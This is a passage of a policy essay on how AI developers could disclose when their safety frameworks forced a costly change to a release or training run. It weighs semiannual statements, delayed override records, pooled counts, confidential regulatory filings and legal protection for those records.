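The least burdensome remedy would be to require each developer to state, twice a year, whether its framework had changed a training run, release or internal deployment and caused a delay of more than, say, a week. It could answer "yes", "no" or "we don't know". This would remove some of the doubt about what a developer's silence means, without revealing its product plans. However, a company that had chosen not to keep records could easily answer "we don't know", and a "yes" would be only an assertion until someone checked it.

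A developer could promise to publish each override record a year after the decision. Christina Zhu notes in slides on Verrecchia's paper that the cost of revealing commercial information may fall over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosure. In the example with the students, cutting the cost from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 2.6 to 2.2. A launch date that was a valuable secret in March 2026 would be worth little to a competitor by March 2027.

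The risk of a lawsuit may last much longer than that, and some security weaknesses stay open for years. Readers would also get the evidence too late to judge the developer's current models. The developer would have to commit to publishing in advance, so that it couldn't release only the flattering cases.

Developers could give their yearly counts of changed plans to a neutral body, which would publish only the sum, so no company would have to face criticism alone. But with so few developers, the sum could reveal a lot. If four companies report 12 changed plans in total, a company that contributed two knows that the other three contributed ten. With two companies, each would learn the other's exact figure.

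All 12 might come from one careful developer, and the public couldn't tell which one. That developer would get no credit, and the other three would look better than they deserved. A combined total could still help show whether frameworks ever force costly decisions, if the companies counted the same way.

Developers already send some risk information to authorities in California and the European Union. They could confidentially add their override records, and the authority could publish a short finding on whether the records supported the company's claims. One reader in the 2024 exchange suggested a similar arrangement with an outside auditor instead of an authority.

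A company may fear a regulator more than the public, because the regulator can fine it. One option is to have one body hold the records and another enforce the law, roughly as American aviation does. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots and others and removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't use the reports to punish the people who filed them. This would be harder with AI, because readers could often guess the developer from a description of the model. A central store of launch plans and security weaknesses would also attract hackers.

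A legislature could prevent plaintiffs and regulators from using an override record against the company that wrote it. Staff might then describe disagreements more honestly. But people harmed by a reckless release could lose the best evidence of what executives knew, and a company might put damaging documents in the protected file to keep them out of court.

A narrower law could protect only the record itself and leave the original emails, test results and launch plans open to discovery. It could also withdraw the protection if the company had falsified or omitted something important. These limits would reduce the abuse, but they might not reassure a cautious lawyer, because the emails are often more embarrassing than the record.

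Nobody has shown that legal fears are the main reason developers rarely publish evidence of costly framework decisions, so a legislature could begin with a two-year pilot that protects deposited records from lawsuits. If developers still deposited almost nothing, legal fears were probably not the main obstacle.
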